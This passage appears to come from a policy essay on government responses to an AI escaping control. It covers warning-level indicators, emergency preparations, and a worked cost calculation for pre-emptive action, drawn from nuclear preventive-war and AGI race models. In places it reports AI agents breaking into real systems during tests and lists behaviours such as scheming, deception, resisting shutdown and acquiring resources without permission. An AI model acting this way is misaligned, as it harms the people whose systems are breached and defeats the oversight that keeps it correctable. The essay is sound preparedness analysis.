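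Better passwords and quick fixes for security flaws would still help keep a rogue AI out of the systems that are easiest to break into. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. It also cites the NCSC's account that AI-assisted attacks by people rose that autumn but exploited no new kinds of weakness. However, Zero Energy already followed many basic security practices, and the best models still got in.

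The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* explains the appeal of this kind of defence, despite its difficulty. If people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, it would not matter much whether the danger came from a misaligned system, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Even published model weights would no longer threaten humanity's survival. Nothing in the British tests suggests that defenders are close to having this ability.

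### Five warning levels

Responders would have a better chance if they noticed the problem before the AI had spread. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Researchers have seen each of them in some form. The number and seriousness of the cases determine the warning level:

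| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
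| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

A common scale would be useful in an emergency meeting. The institute ran two exercises and found that people had widely different understandings of a loss of control. But the OpenAI attack is hard to place on the scale. It harmed a real company and showed several indicators at once, which points to level 4, yet the agents were taking part in a controlled test, which points to level 1. Officials would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases if they wanted a given level to trigger emergency powers.

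The scale also depends on what people have noticed. A system that copied itself abroad and waited wouldn't raise the level until it acted, when the level might jump straight to 5. The lower levels therefore provide better warning of clumsy systems than of patient ones. They also don't yet come with specific countermeasures, which the institute has left to later publications.

### Plans for an emergency

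Writing for RAND in July 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. They said developers should write down who must be told as an incident gets worse, practise the procedure regularly, and prepare containment measures that they can use quickly and adapt. They also said governments should consider making incident reports compulsory and should keep track of computing resources. Their recommendations are most specific about detection and reporting. For containment, they mostly recommend research, which is reasonable when nobody has a method that works.

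Governments' plans for large cyberattacks assume a human attacker. The 2016 US National Cyber Incident Response Plan gave the Justice Department the lead in pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. With a rogue AI, there might be nobody to arrest, and the AI would be running on the victims' computers. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for adding AI systems to the government's incident response playbooks, which would help with an infected server but falls far short of a plan for an AI that has spread worldwide.

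The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not fill this gap, because a company can obey an order to shut down the copies it runs but not those that have escaped. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China have been setting up since September 2026 looks more useful. Participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a line to Beijing that officials had used before the crisis. In December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes how the calculation of risk has changed for all organisations.

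Most of what responders would need takes months or years to build. The Robot Insurgency participants asked for much of the following, and the rest follows from the difficulties with hunter-killers:

| Task during the crisis | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|
| Find out whether an AI is responsible, and whose | Specialists who can analyse an unfamiliar model within hours, and agreements with AI companies to help them |
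| Turn off dangerous robots and vehicles | A register of what is in use, and switches in the hardware |
| Organise the response | Secure communications that do not rely on the ordinary networks |
| Keep water, power, food and medical care going | Clean backups and manual controls |
| Hunt the AI | Tested defensive models, reserved data centres, and legal authority to enter private machines |
| Work with other governments | Contacts who know one another, and prior consent to searches |

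A robot sold without a hardware switch may stay in use for a decade, so a rule requiring manufacturers to fit one would not fully protect people until the older machines were gone. Defensive models would need to rehearse against realistic opponents, which is itself risky, as OpenAI's hacking test showed. Legislatures would have to decide when officials may access private computers. If they waited until the crisis, they would have to decide within days, possibly without working telephones.

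Like early action, these preparations are made in advance, but they are much easier to justify to other countries. Storing clean backups or training specialists threatens nobody and doesn't require agreement on which developer is reckless. However, the cost falls on people who did not create the danger. A water company, for example, would have to pay for manual pumps because an AI company might lose control of a model.

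Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments have a selfish reason to fund preparations. Jackson expects accidents to become routine as countries put AI agents into complicated systems, and expects a country that recovers quickly to keep more of the benefits of AI than one that merely adopted it first. Jackson compares the effort to civil defence and to the preparations for terrorism after 2001, in which households, companies and local authorities all had a part.

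The argument works well for pumps, backups and emergency communications, which would also be useful after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. It works less well for hunter-killers. A government that built a hunter-killer would own a weapon for breaking into other countries' computers, and its rivals would have to take that into account even if the weapon never left the laboratory. Thieves could also steal the hunter-killer's weights, or a careless test could release it.

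## When acting early is worth its cost: a worked calculation

Containing a dangerous system once it is running may fail, but stopping its developers earlier has downsides too, and may turn out to have been unnecessary. A small model can help weigh the two options. Its numbers are invented, so it isn't a basis for deciding what to do about any real project, but it shows what the decision depends on.

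### The rule

Suppose a government is watching one AI project. It can act now, or it can wait and respond only if the system escapes its developer's control. We measure harm in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the project escapes control if left alone | 5% |
| $q$ | Chance that a late response contains it | 80% |
| $L$ | Loss if the late response fails | 1,000 |
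| $R$ | Cost of the escape and the response if it succeeds | 20 |
| $s$ | Chance that early action stops the project | 50% for an attack, 20% for a mild measure |
| $C$ | Cost of early action | 20 for an attack, 1 for a mild measure |

$C$ includes deaths, the good the system might have done, and the chance of war multiplied by the harm a war would do. For example, if an attack does 5 units of direct harm and has a 1.5 percent chance of starting a war that would do 1,000 units of harm, then $C$ is 5 + 0.015 × 1,000 = 20.

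If the government does nothing, its average loss is the chance of an escape multiplied by the average harm an escape would do:

$$p\,[(1-q)L + qR] = 0.05 \times (200 + 16) = 10.8.$$

Early action prevents this loss only if it stops the project, so it is worth its cost if

$$C < s \times p \times [(1-q)L + qR].$$

The attack saves 5.4 on average but costs 20, so it fails the test. A mild measure, such as a licensing rule for chips, stops the project much less often and saves only 2.16, but it passes because it costs 1.

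The attack would pass this test if $q$ were below about 20 percent. For agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, $q$ was probably high, since OpenAI could stop them on its own computers. For a very capable system that had already spread around the world, many participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would have put $q$ near zero. The case for an attack therefore depends on how capable the system will be, and outsiders know least about that before anyone has built it.

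The result also depends on the risk of war. If that risk rose from 1.5 percent to more than 2 percent, the attack would fail the test even if late containment were hopeless.

A 50% chance of stopping a project may be too optimistic, since an attack may only delay it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether countries could sabotage a project repeatedly, and warns that governments may develop the methods too slowly.

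### When a failed attempt makes things worse

Iraq tried harder to get a bomb after Israel destroyed Osirak. Suppose that a failed attack on an AI project similarly makes the developer hurry and raises $p$ from 5 to 8 percent. Half of all attacks fail, so the average loss after an attack is $0.5 \times 0.08 \times 216 = 8.64$. The attack then saves 2.16 instead of 5.4. If failure raised $p$ to 10 percent, the attack would save nothing.

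Backlash matters more for mild measures, because they fail more often. The chip rule in this example leaves the project running 80 percent of the time. If the rule made the developer slightly more careless in those cases, raising $p$ from 5 to about 5.7 percent, it would no longer be worth its cost. So the worry that American chip controls encourage racing is serious even if the effect on each developer is small.

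### Waiting for a warning

The government could also wait for evidence of danger, such as an inspector's report or a leak from the developer's staff. Suppose that such a warning appears for 60 percent of dangerous projects and 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 projects, 500 are dangerous. Warnings appear for 300 of those and for 475 of the 9,500 safe projects. A government that attacks only after a warning makes 775 attacks instead of 10,000.

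Per project, this policy saves 60 percent of 5.4, or 3.24, and costs 7.75 percent of 20, or 1.55, for a net gain of 1.69. Attacking every project would produce a net loss of 14.6. Waiting is better because the warning raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 5 to 39 percent, and at 39 percent an attack saves about 42, twice what it costs.

Even so, 61 percent of these attacks would hit harmless projects. If more than about 14 percent of safe projects set off the warning, the attacks would do more harm than they prevented. The false report about a Chinese ship shows that governments can't assume false alarms will be that rare.

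If better inspection flagged 90 percent of dangerous projects and only 1 percent of safe ones, the policy's gain would rise from 1.69 to about 3.8.

The mild measure gains 1.16 after costs if used at once and 1.22 if used only after a warning, so there is hardly any reason to wait. If one true warning in ten came too late, acting at once would be better. Chip controls in particular take effect too slowly to be saved for an emergency.

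The developer may harden the project while the attacker waits. If that cut the attack's chance of success from 50 percent to below 24 percent, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. Hardening could also make waiting less worthwhile by raising $C$, if it left missiles as the only way to stop the project.

The warning may also come after the escape. OpenAI's decisive alert in July, for instance, came after the break-in. If the government can't tell that it is too late and attacks anyway, the policy is worthwhile only if at least 48 percent of true warnings arrive in time.

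But even if the warning is useless, an immediate attack isn't worthwhile, because the government faces the original choice again, where the attack saves 5.4 and costs 20. Attacking immediately is better than waiting for a reasonably good warning only if the danger is much greater. With $p$ at 10 percent and no chance of late containment, an immediate attack gains 30 and waiting gains 27.9.

### How suspicion grows without news

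A single warning is a crude way to represent intelligence, which usually arrives in pieces or not at all. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state trying to build a nuclear weapon while a rival watches. The programme has to complete two stages, and each takes an unpredictable amount of time. The rival sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing.

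Suppose that a programme has a 20 percent chance each year of completing whichever stage it is in. If the observer has heard nothing for $n$ years since it was last sure that the programme was in the first stage, and no bomb has appeared, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is

$$\frac{0.2n}{1+0.2n}.$$

This comes to 50 percent after five years and 67 percent after ten. The observer attacks if it learns that the programme is in the second stage, or if it has gone so long without news that it considers waiting too dangerous. Bas and Coe assume that the observer would rather fight than tolerate a programme it knew to be that advanced. Each year of waiting extends the peace and may bring reassuring news, but the programme may also succeed in that year.

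Bas and Coe call an attack "mistaken" if the programme was still in the first stage. Such an attack may have been reasonable on the evidence, but the observer could safely have waited. Unlike the simple rule, their analysis recognises that a government can persuade itself to strike without any new evidence of danger. A developer that wants to avoid being attacked has a reason to let outsiders see its progress, at least while it is still at an early stage.

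Silence is less alarming if the second stage is quick. With a 30 percent chance of completing the first stage each year and a 50 percent chance of completing the second, suspicion never rises above 43 percent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. Fully automated AI research might be a very quick last stage, in which case a rival could have little reason for alarm until shortly before it was too late. In the model, though, a quicker second stage usually makes the observer attack sooner, because each period of waiting becomes more dangerous.

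In the model, measures that slow a programme can backfire by making the observer more patient, and the programme may end up more likely to succeed. Better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars rarer, but a small improvement in poor monitoring can also make proliferation more likely, because each reassuring report gives the programme more time. The same could happen with AI if observers relax because chip controls have put a rival a few months further behind.

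Some evidence supports the model's central prediction that attacks come late. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises Bas and Coe's test on 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where estimates put the bomb less than four years away, compared with 1.9 percent where it was further off. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group.

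The two best-known strikes don't fit this pattern. Bas and Coe themselves classify Iraq's programme before the Osirak raid and Syria's before 2007 as being in the first stage, when no attacker expected the programme to succeed soon. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that worked came early. Together, the two studies suggest that governments are most willing to attack when an attack is least likely to work, which would also be a problem for stopping dangerous AI projects.

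In later work, Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late agreement has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer and keep building. An AI developer's government could do the same if it expected rivals to offer more for a halt once its project had become frightening.

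The nuclear model differs from the AI case in two ways. It assumes that the target is trying to build a bomb and that any news about its progress is true, while most AI projects in the calculation above are harmless and some warnings are false. It also assumes that the outcome is tolerable if prevention fails, since the observer makes concessions to the newly armed state and there is no war, but nobody knows of a concession that would satisfy an AI that has escaped control.

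### Why rivals race, and what that does to the sum

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines that second difference by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. Suppose a state loses 10 units by launching a nuclear first strike and would lose another 1,000 if the other side retaliated. If the strike has an even chance of destroying the other side's weapons, the attacker would have to gain more than 1,020 units from success to justify it. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to gain more than 9,100. Worse retaliation gives a state more reason to hold back, and a state that holds back survives.

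A country that holds back in an AI race has no such protection, because it suffers whether or not the leader controls its own AGI. A larger $L$ therefore strengthens the case for acting early. Unfortunately, the outsider may conclude that it should race instead of trying to stop anyone.

RAND has published two sets of game models of this race. In the first, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or speed up by neglecting safety. Speeding up improves a country's chance of developing AGI first, but if either country speeds up, both bear the added risk.

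Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival speeds up has a 25 percent chance of winning. If both keep to the baseline pace, each can expect 60. A country that speeds up alone can expect 80 minus its expected loss from the shared risk. If that loss is less than 20 for each country, each will speed up whatever the other does, and both will end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is more than 20, restraint by both becomes stable, but each will still speed up if it expects the other to.

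This complicates $q$. Suppose speeding up creates the whole 5 percent chance of an escape, with harm on the same scale as before. If late containment is hopeless, the expected harm from the shared risk is 50, and the two countries could both hold back. If late containment works 80 percent of the time, the expected harm is only 10.8, and they race. The switch to racing happens when the chance that late containment works reaches about 61 percent. Preparing for a late response could therefore encourage the recklessness that makes one necessary. This is a reason not to exaggerate how well the preparations would work, but not a good reason to neglect them, since they also save lives if restraint fails.

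Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier while AGI still seems far away, because the benefits of steady progress in the meantime count for more, but that is also when governments feel least need for an agreement. In an example where the shared risk carries a loss of 10, speeding up would be tempting in a single round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as each country gains about 1.1 more per round from it than from speeding up alone. The required advantage rises to 10 per round if the chance is 50 percent, and to 90 if it is 90 percent.

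Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage. In the simplest version, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding pre-emptive strikes, AI "wonder weapons" or repeated play makes the situation less stable. Repetition helps cooperation in some of Abraham and colleagues' games, so its effect evidently depends on what else the model includes. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the players count existential risks that build up over time. In both sets of models, countries need to take the shared danger seriously before restraint makes sense to them. Abraham and colleagues stress that the countries also need some way to check on each other.

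### Objections to doing such sums

People might object that the calculation breaks down if $L$ is infinite. Human extinction would end every future life as well as every present one, and some people would consider it far worse than anything a government could do to prevent it. If $L$ is a million, the attack saves about 5,000 and passes easily. But if $L$ is infinite, even absurd measures would pass as long as they had the slightest chance of helping.

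But a nuclear war might also be a loss without limit, so we have to compare the chances of the two catastrophes. In the example, the attack lowers the chance of an uncontained escape from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the attack has more than a 0.5 percent chance of starting an equally terrible war, it makes catastrophe more likely. With the backlash included, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. A very large $L$ therefore strengthens the case for measures that can't start a war much more than the case for bombing.

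The rule also leaves out other projects. Stopping one developer achieves little if a competitor would build the same system just as carelessly. If the chance of this is 80 percent, the attack saves about 1.1 instead of 5.4, and the mild measure saves 0.43, which is less than its cost. Even a mild measure is not worth taking if it restrains only one of several close competitors. This favours treaties and laws that cover many developers, although they are harder to get.

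Adding up harms also leaves out who suffers them. The people living near a bombed data centre never agreed to die for everyone else's safety, and many moral traditions hold that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. People who would die after a loss of control didn't agree to the developer's risk-taking either, so doing nothing isn't neutral. A government may also ignore harm to foreigners. If 15 of the attack's 20 units of harm fall on them, such a government will count 5 units of harm against a benefit of 5.4 and attack. For this reason alone, it seems unwise to let the government that would carry out a strike be the only one to do the calculation.

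The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may lack information that their rivals have, or draw different conclusions from the same information. Someone who wants a strike can also justify it by choosing a low enough $q$. It is therefore more useful to ask how likely an escape would have to be before each measure became worthwhile:

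| Chance that a late response works | Mild measure pays if $p$ is above | Attack pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

People who disagree about $p$ can still agree about what to do. If late containment works 80 percent of the time, someone who puts the chance of an escape at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 15 percent should both accept the mild measure and reject the attack. The costs are invented too, but their order would reverse only if the cost of an attack were far lower or the cost of a licensing rule far higher.

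Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similar approach to uncertainty, in which the United States prioritizes measures that would help avoid disaster however AGI develops and keeps its long-term options open. The rule above leaves out the value of keeping options open, so it somewhat overstates the case for attacks. Unlike a missile strike, a licensing rule can be reversed if the government learns next year that $p$ is really 0.1 percent.
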